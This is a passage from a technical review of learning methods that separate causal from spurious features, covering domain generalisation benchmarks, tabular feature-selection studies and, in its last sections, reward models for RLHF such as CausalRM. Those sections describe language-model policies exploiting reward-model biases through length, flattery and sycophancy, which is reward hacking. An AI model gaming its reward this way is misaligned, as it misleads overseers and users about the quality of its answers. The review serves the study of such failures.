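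A more basic problem is that the swaps test how much the classifier depends on a segment, while the PNS concerns how much the label depends on it. Suppose a classifier for Coloured MNIST relies only on colour, and one segment holds colour and another holds shape. In the two training environments, keeping only colour gives an error of at most 20%, and replacing colour leaves 50% of the answers right, for a total of 0.7. Keeping only shape gives an error of 50%, and replacing shape leaves up to 90% right, for a total of 1.4. The test would therefore select colour, which has the lower total. Cheng and Li prove that causal segments score better, but their theorem assumes that s fully determines the label, that the segments already separate s from z, and that data are unlimited.

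Their experiments do not cover this case. They trained on four versions of MNIST, including blurred and noisy digits, and tested on four others, including inverted and thinned ones. Accuracy on the new versions averaged 87.4%, compared with 57.9% for ERM and about 72% for IRM. On PACS, with two styles for training and two for testing, it averaged 91.4%, compared with 83.5% for ERM. But each change to the digits applied equally to every class, so the altered appearance did not help predict the label in training.

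### Estimating the effect of a named attribute

If the training data include labels for attributes such as rotation or colour, a learner can estimate how much each one affects the label. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, do this in two stages. They first estimate the average change in the label when an attribute a changes, written TE_a. They then train the classifier with a penalty

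(change in the prediction when a changes − TE_a)².

If the estimated effect is zero, the penalty pushes the classifier to ignore the attribute. If the effect is large, the classifier may keep using the attribute, so no one has to sort the attributes into causal and spurious beforehand. In one task, rotation is the spurious attribute and the label depends on a digit's colour as well as its identity, so a method that always removed colour would fail.

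The penalty requires a second version of each input with the attribute changed. This is easy to make when the attribute is an image's rotation. For tweets, Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the cues to the author's race.

The estimates are least reliable when the spurious correlation is strong. In the digit task, rotation has no effect on the label, and both estimators gave values near zero when rotation and label were unrelated. When rotation and label agreed 99% of the time, the estimates were 0.27 and 0.31. In a synthetic text task with a hidden confounder, they reached 0.67 and 0.70, although the true effect was again zero. With estimates this wrong, the penalty would encourage the classifier to rely on the spurious attribute.

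Kumar and colleagues argue that errors in the estimated effects matter less than they seem to. They prove that, for a linear classifier on features that already separate the attributes, the estimates can be good enough if they are sufficiently larger for the causal attributes than for the spurious ones. The proof uses a different penalty, which shrinks each feature's weight in inverse proportion to its estimated effect. In the digit and tweet experiments, the trained classifier's output changed less than any competitor's when the spurious attribute changed, but its accuracy was about the same as ERM's. The method has no guarantee for anti-causal tasks.

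### When no selection can work

The table lists what each method needs besides inputs and labels, and what it assumes about the features.

| Method | Extra information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small held-out set | A linear layer can extract s from the features |
| Whitening | None | Spurious features vary most |
| ISR | Environment labels | Within each class, only z changes between environments |
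| CAUSAL-REP | None | Labels depend only on the input, with overlap |
| Segment swapping | Domain labels | Segments already separate s from z |
| Causal effect penalty | Attribute labels and altered inputs | Estimated effects rank the attributes correctly |

All of these methods can fail if one feature encodes both factors. Let s (the bird) and z (the background) each be +1 or −1, and suppose the network's only useful feature is s + z. This feature is 0 whenever bird and background disagree, so no last layer can tell the birds apart on those images, which are the ones where the spurious correlation fails. If the network also has a feature equal to z, subtracting it recovers s. Retraining on balanced data can find this solution, but a method that drops the second feature because it is spurious rules it out. If the two features are s·z and z, no linear layer can recover s, although multiplying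 them would.

Selection is also useless if the network never learned s. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images in two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the label. When the halves agreed in every training image, the networks relied on the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. Logistic regression on their features, trained on balanced data, still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing. It failed when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. When the halves disagreed in 1% of the training images, it succeeded with cars and trucks too.

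Unlike these networks, the Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains dozens of bird species, so it probably had most of the features it needed before training on Waterbirds. This may be why it still recognised birds on a grey background even when the background had always matched the bird in training.

Even large pretrained networks can lack some of the features needed. Given images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a network trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining only its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

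## Tests of causal features against all features

Discarding non-causal features is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss of accuracy in new environments than it causes. Tabular data allow a direct test because each column is a named quantity, such as age or income, and a researcher can choose which columns to keep. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared such choices on 16 prediction tasks. On every task, models that used all columns were at least as accurate, within sampling error, as models that used only causal ones, both in the training domains and outside them.

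### Sorting the columns

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with natural differences between places or groups of people. The other two use US household surveys. Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue for an effect in the other direction.
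- An arguably causal feature may affect the label, but either this is uncertain or the label may also affect the feature. This set includes all the causal features.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label.

The remaining columns appear only in the full set. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Diet is only arguably causal, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is anti-causal.

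The table shows five of the tasks, with the domain held out for testing and the number of columns in each set.

| Task | Held-out domain | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
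| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model on each set, including gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and IRM. They tried 50 settings for each and chose the most accurate on held-out data from the training domains.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training domains

The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the causal set on all 16 tasks. On seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label. When models moved to the new domain, those using all features lost significantly less accuracy than those using causal features on seven tasks. The causal model lost less on only one task, predicting death in hospital, where it predicted the more common label.

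*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same sorting on eight of the datasets. The table gives the average accuracies as percentages. XGBoost is a gradient-boosted tree method, and V-REx penalises differences in error between environments.

| Method | Training domains: causal | Arguably causal | All | New domain: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
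| XGBoost | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal set added 6.8 points in the new domain, and adding the remaining columns gained only another 0.3. Three of the five methods did slightly better in the new domain without the remaining columns. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings per method, so differences this small mean little. The results are strong evidence against using only the few columns that are certainly causal, but much weaker evidence on whether to leave out columns that are probably not causal.

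Some non-causal features did help. When Nastl and Hardt removed features one at a time, accuracy in the new domain fell significantly without marital status in the income task and without political opinions in the voting task. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

Automatic methods did not find a better selection of features. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. Two classic causal discovery algorithms each returned high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt regard it as an effect.

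### Whether the chosen features were stable

The sorting of features into causal and non-causal rests on human judgement, and Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that it did not select stable features. In the income task, for example, the relation between the label and two of the causal features, race and place of birth, changed considerably between domains. Many non-causal features had a nearly constant relation to the label, so it is unsurprising that they helped prediction.

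Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with

y = a·x + k·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the feature they call causal, r is a group of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. The constant k is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test. If x and r are independent and b·r has mean 0 and variance V, a model that uses only x has an expected squared error of 1 + V in both tests. A model that uses everything has an error of 1 if k stays the same but 1 + 4V if k changes sign. However, r affects y directly in this equation, so the simulation shows the advantage of stable features over unstable ones, and not of causes over non-causes.

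Nastl and Hardt tested whether misclassifying a single feature could change their conclusion. They removed causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. The conclusion changed only for ASSISTments, a dataset of students' answers in an online learning tool, where removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy at new schools. This feature was harmful even though it is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly. They also tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. The only subsets that beat the full set were in ASSISTments, and all of them lacked the skill feature. This test is less sensitive because a random subset omits useful features along with any harmful ones.

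Another reason for instability is that the tables omit some causes. Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders, such as state economic policies that affect both household income and food stamp use. If these policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamp use can differ too, even if income is a cause of food stamp use.

When a cause is unobserved, a non-causal column can help by serving as a proxy for it. Suppose y = x + u, where the hidden cause u is independent of x and has variance 1. The mean of u is 0 in training and 2 in the test. Predicting from x alone gives a mean squared error of 1 in training and 5 in the test. Now add a column w = u + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25 and w has no effect on y. The best training predictor is x + 0.8w, which has an error of 0.2 in training and 0.36 in the test.

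Reddy and colleagues found the same benefit in their simulations. Their evidence that hidden confounding explains the real datasets is less direct, because they measured changes between domains in the features, the labels and the relations between them, and such changes can have other causes.

### What the worst-case guarantee says

The main theoretical argument for causal features concerns the worst case. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove it for a set S of observed features under two assumptions:

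- The distribution of y given the features in S is the same in all training environments.
- This relation is linear: y = α·x_S + ε, where the noise ε is independent of x_S and has the same distribution in every training environment.

Let 𝒫 contain every possible test distribution in which y given x_S keeps this distribution, apart from a technical condition on densities. The other features may change in any way. The theorem states that the predictor α·x_S, which gives zero weight to every feature outside S, has the smallest possible value of

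sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(y − β·x)²]

among all linear predictors β·x.

The reasoning is the same as for shape in Coloured MNIST. The error of α·x_S equals the variance of ε in every distribution in 𝒫, and no predictor can achieve a lower error in the distributions where the features outside S are noise unrelated to x_S and y.

The theorem does not require S to consist of causes. Causes are natural candidates, but S may also include a stable effect of the label. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that no one can test on training data whether the relation between S and the label will also hold in the new environment.

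The guarantee can fail to help in practice for two reasons. If a hidden cause changes between domains, the chosen features may not form a stable set, and the theorem then does not apply. Even if the set is stable, the test domain may be far from the worst distribution in 𝒫. In the earlier example with y = s + noise and z = y + noise, the noise in z had variance 1 in training and 9 in the other environment. Using both features is better than using s alone as long as this variance stays below 3 in the test domain. Natural differences between US regions may well fall below such a threshold. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did best only when the shift was strong and affected the anti-causal features alone.

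Nastl and Hardt argue, as a further explanation, that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier that is best in one is best in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, so that P(y | x) stays the same, but not in general. The training and test environments of Coloured MNIST are also positive reweightings of each other, yet the best classifier follows colour in one and does the opposite in the other.

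Causal features can also give lower error on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show this with a feature z = γy + noise, where γ varies at random between environments. If γ has mean zero, a predictor trained on all features of the pooled data has a larger average error in new environments than one based on the stable set. If the mean is not zero, this happens only when γ varies enough.

### Relearning z from unlabelled data

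Instead of discarding z, a model can learn what it means in the new environment. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, do this without any labels from that environment. Their method, stable feature boosting, uses predictions from s as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels. If s and z are independent given the label, their predictions combine as

log-odds(y | s, z) = log-odds(y | s) + log-odds(y | z) − log-odds(y).

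The method keeps the prediction from s and replaces the one from z:

1. Predict a pseudo-label ŷ for each new input from s alone.
2. Train a model to predict ŷ from z, which gives P(ŷ = 1 | z).
3. Correct for the errors in the pseudo-labels: P(y = 1 | z) = (P(ŷ = 1 | z) + h₀ − 1) / (h₀ + h₁ − 1), where h₀ and h₁ are the shares of true 0s and 1s that s classifies correctly.
4. Combine the corrected prediction with the one from s.

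In Coloured MNIST, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so h₀ and h₁ are both 0.75. Suppose colour matches the label only 10% of the time in the new environment. Among images with the colour that used to indicate a 1, the pseudo-label is 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. The correction gives (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.10, which is the true probability. The model can then use the reversed colour correlation to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape alone. If colour matched the label half the time, the correction would give 0.5 and the model would ignore colour.

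With unlimited unlabelled data, Eastwood and colleagues' method reaches the best possible predictor for the new environment if P(y | s) is stable, s predicts the label better than chance, and s and z are independent given the label. The last condition fails if the background affects how often the model misidentifies the shape. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time and colour is uninformative, but errors in the pseudo-labels follow colour slightly, so that P(ŷ = 1 | z) is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The correction then gives (0.6 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.7, which doubles the error from 0.1 to 0.2. If shape were right only 55% of the time, the correction would multiply such errors by 10.

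The first condition fails when base rates change, as in the two-clinic example. Li and colleagues, in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, therefore assume that P(s | y) is stable instead. They group the terms of the formula differently:

log-odds(y | s, z) = log-odds(y | z) + [log-odds(y | s) − log-odds(y)].

The part in brackets measures how strongly s favours one label over the other, regardless of the base rate. Li and colleagues learn this part in training and freeze it, then account for a new base rate by relearning the prediction from z.

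The model also uses z to estimate which training environment a new input most resembles. A separate predictor for each training environment gives P(y | z, e), and the model averages these predictors with weights P(e | z). This can help when s carries little information about the label and the pseudo-labels are poor.

The model must first separate s from z, which Li and colleagues do with a variational autoencoder. Their identification result, adapted from Kong and colleagues, requires at least one more environment than z has dimensions, so z can have at most two dimensions when training on three PACS styles. Adding z can help only if it carries information about the label that s does not.

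The table gives average accuracy in per cent. DomainNet is a larger collection of images in six styles, and GMDG is a recent domain generalisation method.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.0 | 67.6 | 40.9 |
| IRM | 78.3 | 67.2 | 33.9 |
| Stable feature boosting | 81.2 | 69.6 | 43.5 |
| GMDG | 81.5 | 71.7 | 44.6 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 83.4 | 72.0 | 44.8 |

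Both relearning methods beat ERM on all three datasets, but they also adapted to unlabelled images from the test domain, which ERM did not use. Li and colleagues' lead over GMDG was 1.9 points on PACS and at most 0.3 on the other two datasets. These benchmarks mostly change image style, so they do not test whether relearning works when a correlation reverses. Li and colleagues' simulation is not a demanding test of this either. ERM and IRM scored just above 50%, but the label was a function of the environment alone, so any feature that revealed the environment also revealed the label.

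### When to discard z

A short calculation shows how much change a model can tolerate if it cannot relearn z. Let f(s) be the stable prediction and r = y − f(s) its error. Let d be the part of z that s does not predict in training. A model that uses z adds b·d to its prediction, where b is the slope of r on d in training. If this slope is b′ in the new environment and d has mean square v there, then

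squared error with z − squared error without z = v(b² − 2bb′).

This is negative when b′/b is greater than ½, so using z with its training weight helps as long as the link between z and the label keeps more than half its original strength. In the example with noise in z, the slope is ½ in training and 1/(1 + noise variance) in the new environment, which gives the noise variance threshold of 3 found above.

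The weight can also lie between full and zero. Suppose b is positive and b′ could lie anywhere in some range. The weight with the lowest worst-case error is the smallest slope in the range if the whole range is above zero, and zero if the range includes zero. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues gives zero weight to z because its link to the label can vanish or reverse within 𝒫.

Labelled examples from the new environment change the calculation. Suppose z would explain a share R² of the variance that s leaves unexplained, and using it requires k new weights. Estimating these from n labelled examples adds an error of roughly k(1 − R²)/n times that variance, so relearning is worthwhile if

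n > k(1 − R²)/R².

If R² is 10%, one weight takes about 10 examples and 50 weights take about 450.

Choosing among a few ready-made predictors can take fewer labels. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with several candidate feature sets, such as the causes of a disease alone or the causes plus a symptom that may be stable. With ample training data and a limited change in the features' distribution, finding the best of M candidates takes a number of labels that grows as log(M)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the others. They prove that no algorithm can do this reliably with substantially fewer labels, while ordinary cross-validation may need a number that grows as 1/Δ².

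These results give a simple rule:

1. If the new environment provides enough labelled examples, relearn the weight on z.
2. If it provides only unlabelled inputs, relearn z from pseudo-labels, provided s predicts well and its errors are unrelated to z given the label.
3. If it provides neither, give z the smallest weight that its link to the label might still justify, and discard it if that link could vanish or reverse.

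Nastl and Hardt describe a medical case that falls under the third point. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying and could be treated at home. In the data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. If doctors sent them home because of a model's prediction, they would lose that protection and the correlation could reverse. Data on asthma patients treated at home would exist only after some had been put at risk.

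## Reward models that score only the causal factor: CausalRM

In the pneumonia example, acting on a model's predictions could reverse the correlation behind them. Training a language model to score well on a reward model causes a similar problem. The language model learns to produce whatever earns a high reward, so any spurious feature that raises the reward becomes more common and less informative. CausalRM, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is meant to prevent this by computing the reward from causal factors only.

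### How a language model exploits a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, r, for how good the response is. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one an annotator preferred. The usual Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

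Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model, called the policy, to maximise the average reward minus a penalty β times its divergence from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the solution to this problem:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β).

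The exponential can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives the longer answer about 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give either answer ends up e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to give the longer one.

Biases of this kind are common in preference data. In the evidence Lamparth and colleagues collected, a rule that favours longer answers reproduces 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Agreement with the user's beliefs is also among the best predictors of human preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions that five reward models had judged correctly and retested the models with the user's suggested answer added. All five showed statistically significant sycophancy, a tendency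 to reward agreement with the user, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

Accuracy on held-out pairs may not reveal the problem, because the spurious feature helps there too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it.

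### Penalising a named attribute

If developers know which attribute is spurious, they can train the reward model to ignore it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by an attribute such as length and add a penalty for differences between the bins:

preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin i, rewards in bin j).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty is zero if rewards have the same distribution in every bin.

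Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a reward to ignore the attribute. For example, a reward could add a point to long answers on half the prompts and to short answers on the other half. Its distribution would be the same for long and short answers, although changing the length of any answer would change its reward. The condition can also be too strict. If long answers really are better on average, a correct reward has different distributions in different bins, and the penalty distorts it. Domain-adversarial training had the same problem with hospitals whose disease rates differed.

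A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on data in which a flattering phrase usually came with the preferred answer. They trained a policy with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

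The conditional penalty did less well on film reviews. Among reviews that mentioned comedy, it lowered sentiment classification accuracy from 75.8% to 56.4%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 89.5%. Lamparth and colleagues caution that a failed training run could explain drops like this.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty again with small models, varying how strongly the spurious feature was linked to the label and recording the worst accuracy. The penalty raised the worst accuracy from 47% to 54% in a sycophancy test. In a test where the colour or size of a shoe was correlated with the sentiment of its review, the increase was only from 31% to 34%, well below the 49% of random scoring.

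Other methods also need a list of biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures each bias with a simple statistic, such as the number of characters, paragraph breaks or exclamation marks. A policy can still exploit any bias missing from the list.

### How CausalRM divides the embedding

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, designed CausalRM to work without such a list. A standard reward model uses a pretrained language model to turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called an embedding, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. CausalRM adds several parts between the embedding and the reward:

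1. An encoder maps h to two random vectors. One, s′, has 128 dimensions and is meant to hold the causal factor. The other, z′, has 512 dimensions and is meant to hold everything else.
2. A reward head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in s′. It has no access to z′.
3. A decoder rebuilds h from s′ and z′ together.
4. An adversary predicts from z′ alone which response the annotator preferred.

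Training minimises

L_pref + 0.001·KL(s′) + 0.001·KL(z′) + 0.001·‖h − ĥ‖² − 0.05·L_adv.

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, computed from s′.
- KL(s′) and KL(z′) are compression penalties. Each measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard normal distribution that is the same for every response, so storing more information costs more.
- ‖h − ĥ‖² is the error in the rebuilt embedding ĥ. It discourages the encoder from losing information.
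- L_adv is the adversary's preference loss. The adversary learns to make it small, while the encoder learns to make it large by removing from z′ anything that predicts the preference.

The last term uses gradient reversal, as domain-adversarial training does. The adversary's gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the same update improves the adversary and makes the encoder's output less useful to it.

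### Where a spurious feature ends up

If the aim is to block spurious correlations, the adversary removes information from the wrong part. Length, for example, is a problem because it predicts preference in the training data, which is also why the adversary removes it from z′. The embedding still contains length, so the reconstruction term encourages the model to store it in s′, where the reward head can use it.

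A small calculation suggests how strong this effect is. Suppose the model's estimate of quality identifies the preferred response in 75% of pairs, length identifies it in 70%, and their errors are independent. The preference loss is 0.562 if the reward uses quality alone and 0.500 if it uses both. Moving length from z′ to s′ therefore lowers the objective by 0.062, and the adversary's term lowers it by another 0.004.

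Only compression could counteract this. Storing a response's length to within 1% of its usual spread adds about 4.6 to the KL term, or 9.2 for a pair of responses. At a weight of 0.001, that adds 0.009 to the loss, much less than the 0.062 gained. The increase is the same whether the length is stored in z′ or s′, so compression gives no reason to prefer z′.

Compression helps if length adds nothing to the prediction once the model knows the quality. In this fully informative case, which Ahuja and colleagues described, the smallest s′ that predicts preference leaves length out. If length is still correlated with preference, however, the adversary and the reconstruction term continue to push it towards s′. The reward head could give length a weight of zero, but Nagarajan and colleagues showed that training can put weight on a feature the model does not need. Real preference data are also far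 from the fully informative case, since reward models in these experiments predict only about 70% of dialogue preferences correctly.

CausalRM's objective treats quality and length alike, because neither the split nor the adversary contains information about which one causes preference. If length predicted preference as well as quality does, swapping the two would leave every term unchanged. CausalRM should reliably move information to z′ only when that information does not predict preference, and such information is not a source of spurious correlation.

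The word "causal" is also ambiguous for preference data. If annotators choose an answer because it flatters them, flattery is a cause of the label, and a model that recovered every cause of the label would include flattery. Wang and colleagues show this possibility in their causal diagram as an arrow from the spurious attribute to the preference label. Developers want the model to recover the causes of the response's real quality, which the label measures imperfectly.

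### The identification theorem

An appendix by Yang and colleagues does contain an identification theorem. It states that the learned s′ is an invertible function of the true causal factor s under these conditions:

- The embedding is an invertible mixture of s and z, and the reward depends only on s and noise.
- Several environments differ only in how z arises, and they differ enough that any event depending on z has a different probability in at least two of them.
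- The learned s′ has the same distribution in every environment.
- s is the smallest representation sufficient to predict the reward, and s′ is also sufficient.

The proof follows the argument that Kong and colleagues used to separate content from style.

The theorem does not apply to CausalRM as trained. Training uses one pooled dataset without environment labels, and no term in the objective makes the distribution of s′ the same across environments. With only one environment, the third condition holds trivially and the second cannot hold. Yang and colleagues say that recovering causal mechanisms from observational preference data is an open challenge in general, and suggest using several environments or a measured stand-in for z in future work.

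Ng and colleagues prove two results that rely on such additional information. The first uses a named attribute, such as length, in place of the environment and recovers the factors that are independent of that attribute. If the attribute is length, any aspect of quality correlated with length therefore counts as spurious.

The second result uses several annotators and needs no named attribute. Suppose one annotator judges responses by accuracy, clarity and length, and another by accuracy, clarity and flattery. They share two factors, accuracy and clarity. The theorem recovers this shared block if each annotator's reward is a linear function of the hidden factors and these functions vary enough. The shared block is the right one only if every annotator uses all the desired factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator. If everyone likes flattery, it looks the same in the data as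 a genuine cause of quality.

Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named attribute. Its worst-case accuracy was 63% on sycophancy and 60% on the shoe reviews, higher than the MMD penalty's on both. Lamparth and colleagues object that the guarantee depends on an assumed causal graph that preference data cannot confirm, and that the experiments are small or synthetic.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

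Yang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and on dialogue, and compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier methods, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM adds an objective that contrasts preferred and rejected responses, and InfoRM compresses the embedding but doesn't split it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response received the higher reward, averaged over benchmarks. "In" means the test pairs come from the training distribution, and "out" means they come from other datasets. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy each model lost in the artificial-prefix test described below.

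| Method | Mathematics, in | Mathematics, out | Dialogue, in | Dialogue, out | Lost to prefix, in | Lost to prefix, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

CausalRM had the highest average accuracy in all four settings and lost the least accuracy to the prefix. On out-of-distribution pairs, it led the standard model by 2.6 points for both tasks. However, the standard model scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (60.2% against 58.4%), and on ASDiv, a set of school word problems (90.5% against 89.9%). It also scored higher on SHP, which contains preferences from online forums, but the difference (54.2% against 53.9%) was smaller than the variation between runs.

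The mathematics benchmarks are a weak test of spurious correlation. Every method scored higher outside the training distribution than inside it, probably because most of the out-of-distribution problems are easier. A model that relied on a spurious correlation should have scored lower on those problems if the correlation had reversed.

### Tests with a prefix, length and edited answers

The prefix experiment is more informative because Yang and colleagues controlled the correlation. They added the same polite opening sentence to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the dialogue training data. If they added it independently to each response, exactly one response has the prefix in 68% of pairs, and the preferred response is the one with the prefix in 94% of those pairs. In the test data, they added the prefix to 30% of both preferred and rejected responses, so it no longer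 indicated which response was better.

In about 42% of the pairs in that test, exactly one response has the prefix. If the standard model always chose the prefixed response in those pairs and kept its 70.6% accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall by about 9 points. It actually fell by 11.4 points, which suggests that the model relied heavily on the prefix. CausalRM lost 1.7 points on average, but 3.6 on SHP, where InfoRM lost only 0.4.

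This result is better than the analysis of the objective would suggest. The prefix is a strong predictor, so the adversary should push it into s′. Yang and colleagues also removed parts of CausalRM one at a time. The table shows the in-distribution accuracy in the prefix test.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.6 |
| No reconstruction | 70.2 |
| No compression of s′ | 70.1 |
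| No adversary | 67.3 |
| No split (equivalent to InfoRM) | 66.8 |
| No compression of z′ | 63.9 |
| No compression of either part | 46.0 |

The adversary clearly helped. Compressing s′ made almost no difference by itself, even though it is the only step that could in principle exclude the prefix. Yang and colleagues say the adversary helps because it removes predictive information from z′. But this does not explain why s′ contains less of the prefix, since the reward head never receives z′.

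One possible explanation is that the reversed error signal also reaches the language model that produces h, since training updates the whole network. The signal may weaken any feature that a linear adversary can easily use, such as a fixed opening sentence, wherever that feature is stored. If so, the method would work only when the spurious feature is easier to detect than quality, and it could weaken the causal factor when quality is easier to detect. Flattery that varies in wording and depends on the user's opinion would be a harder test than a fixed sentence.

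Yang and colleagues tested for length bias by grouping the preferred mathematics solutions by length and comparing the groups' average rewards. The preferred solutions are correct, so a good reward model should give each group about the same average. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 with an MMD penalty on length, and 0.12 for ODIN, a model with separate outputs for quality and length. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

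The MMD penalty also did worse in the prefix test, with an in-distribution accuracy of 67.1%, even though it received the spurious attribute and CausalRM did not. All these comparisons come from CausalRM's developers.

A third test changed only the final answer of a mathematical solution. When a correct answer became wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model and 29.1% for InfoRM. When a wrong answer became correct, CausalRM's reward rose in 86.6% of cases. This shows that its reward depends more on the answer, but a reward can respond to both the answer and a spurious feature.

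### What happens after the policy is trained

A reward model can pass tests on fixed responses and still cause problems once a policy optimises it. Lamparth and colleagues call one such problem reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. When they trained a small language model with a penalty on response length, its average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A likely reason is that shorter answers have less room for expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to penalise anyway.

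They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule this out. They construct four cases that share a reward model, a correction and test data, and differ only in the policy's starting point. Every score on the test data is therefore identical across the cases, even one that uses the true reward. After optimisation, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, it succeeds but another bias changes. In the third, it shifts the policy to another bias without improving the true reward, and in the fourth, it lowers the true reward without any such shift.

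Lamparth and colleagues found that a published length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a pooled set of responses. But a policy has to choose between responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When one of the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

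Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works, including those of Wang and Ng but not CausalRM, and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had worked. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

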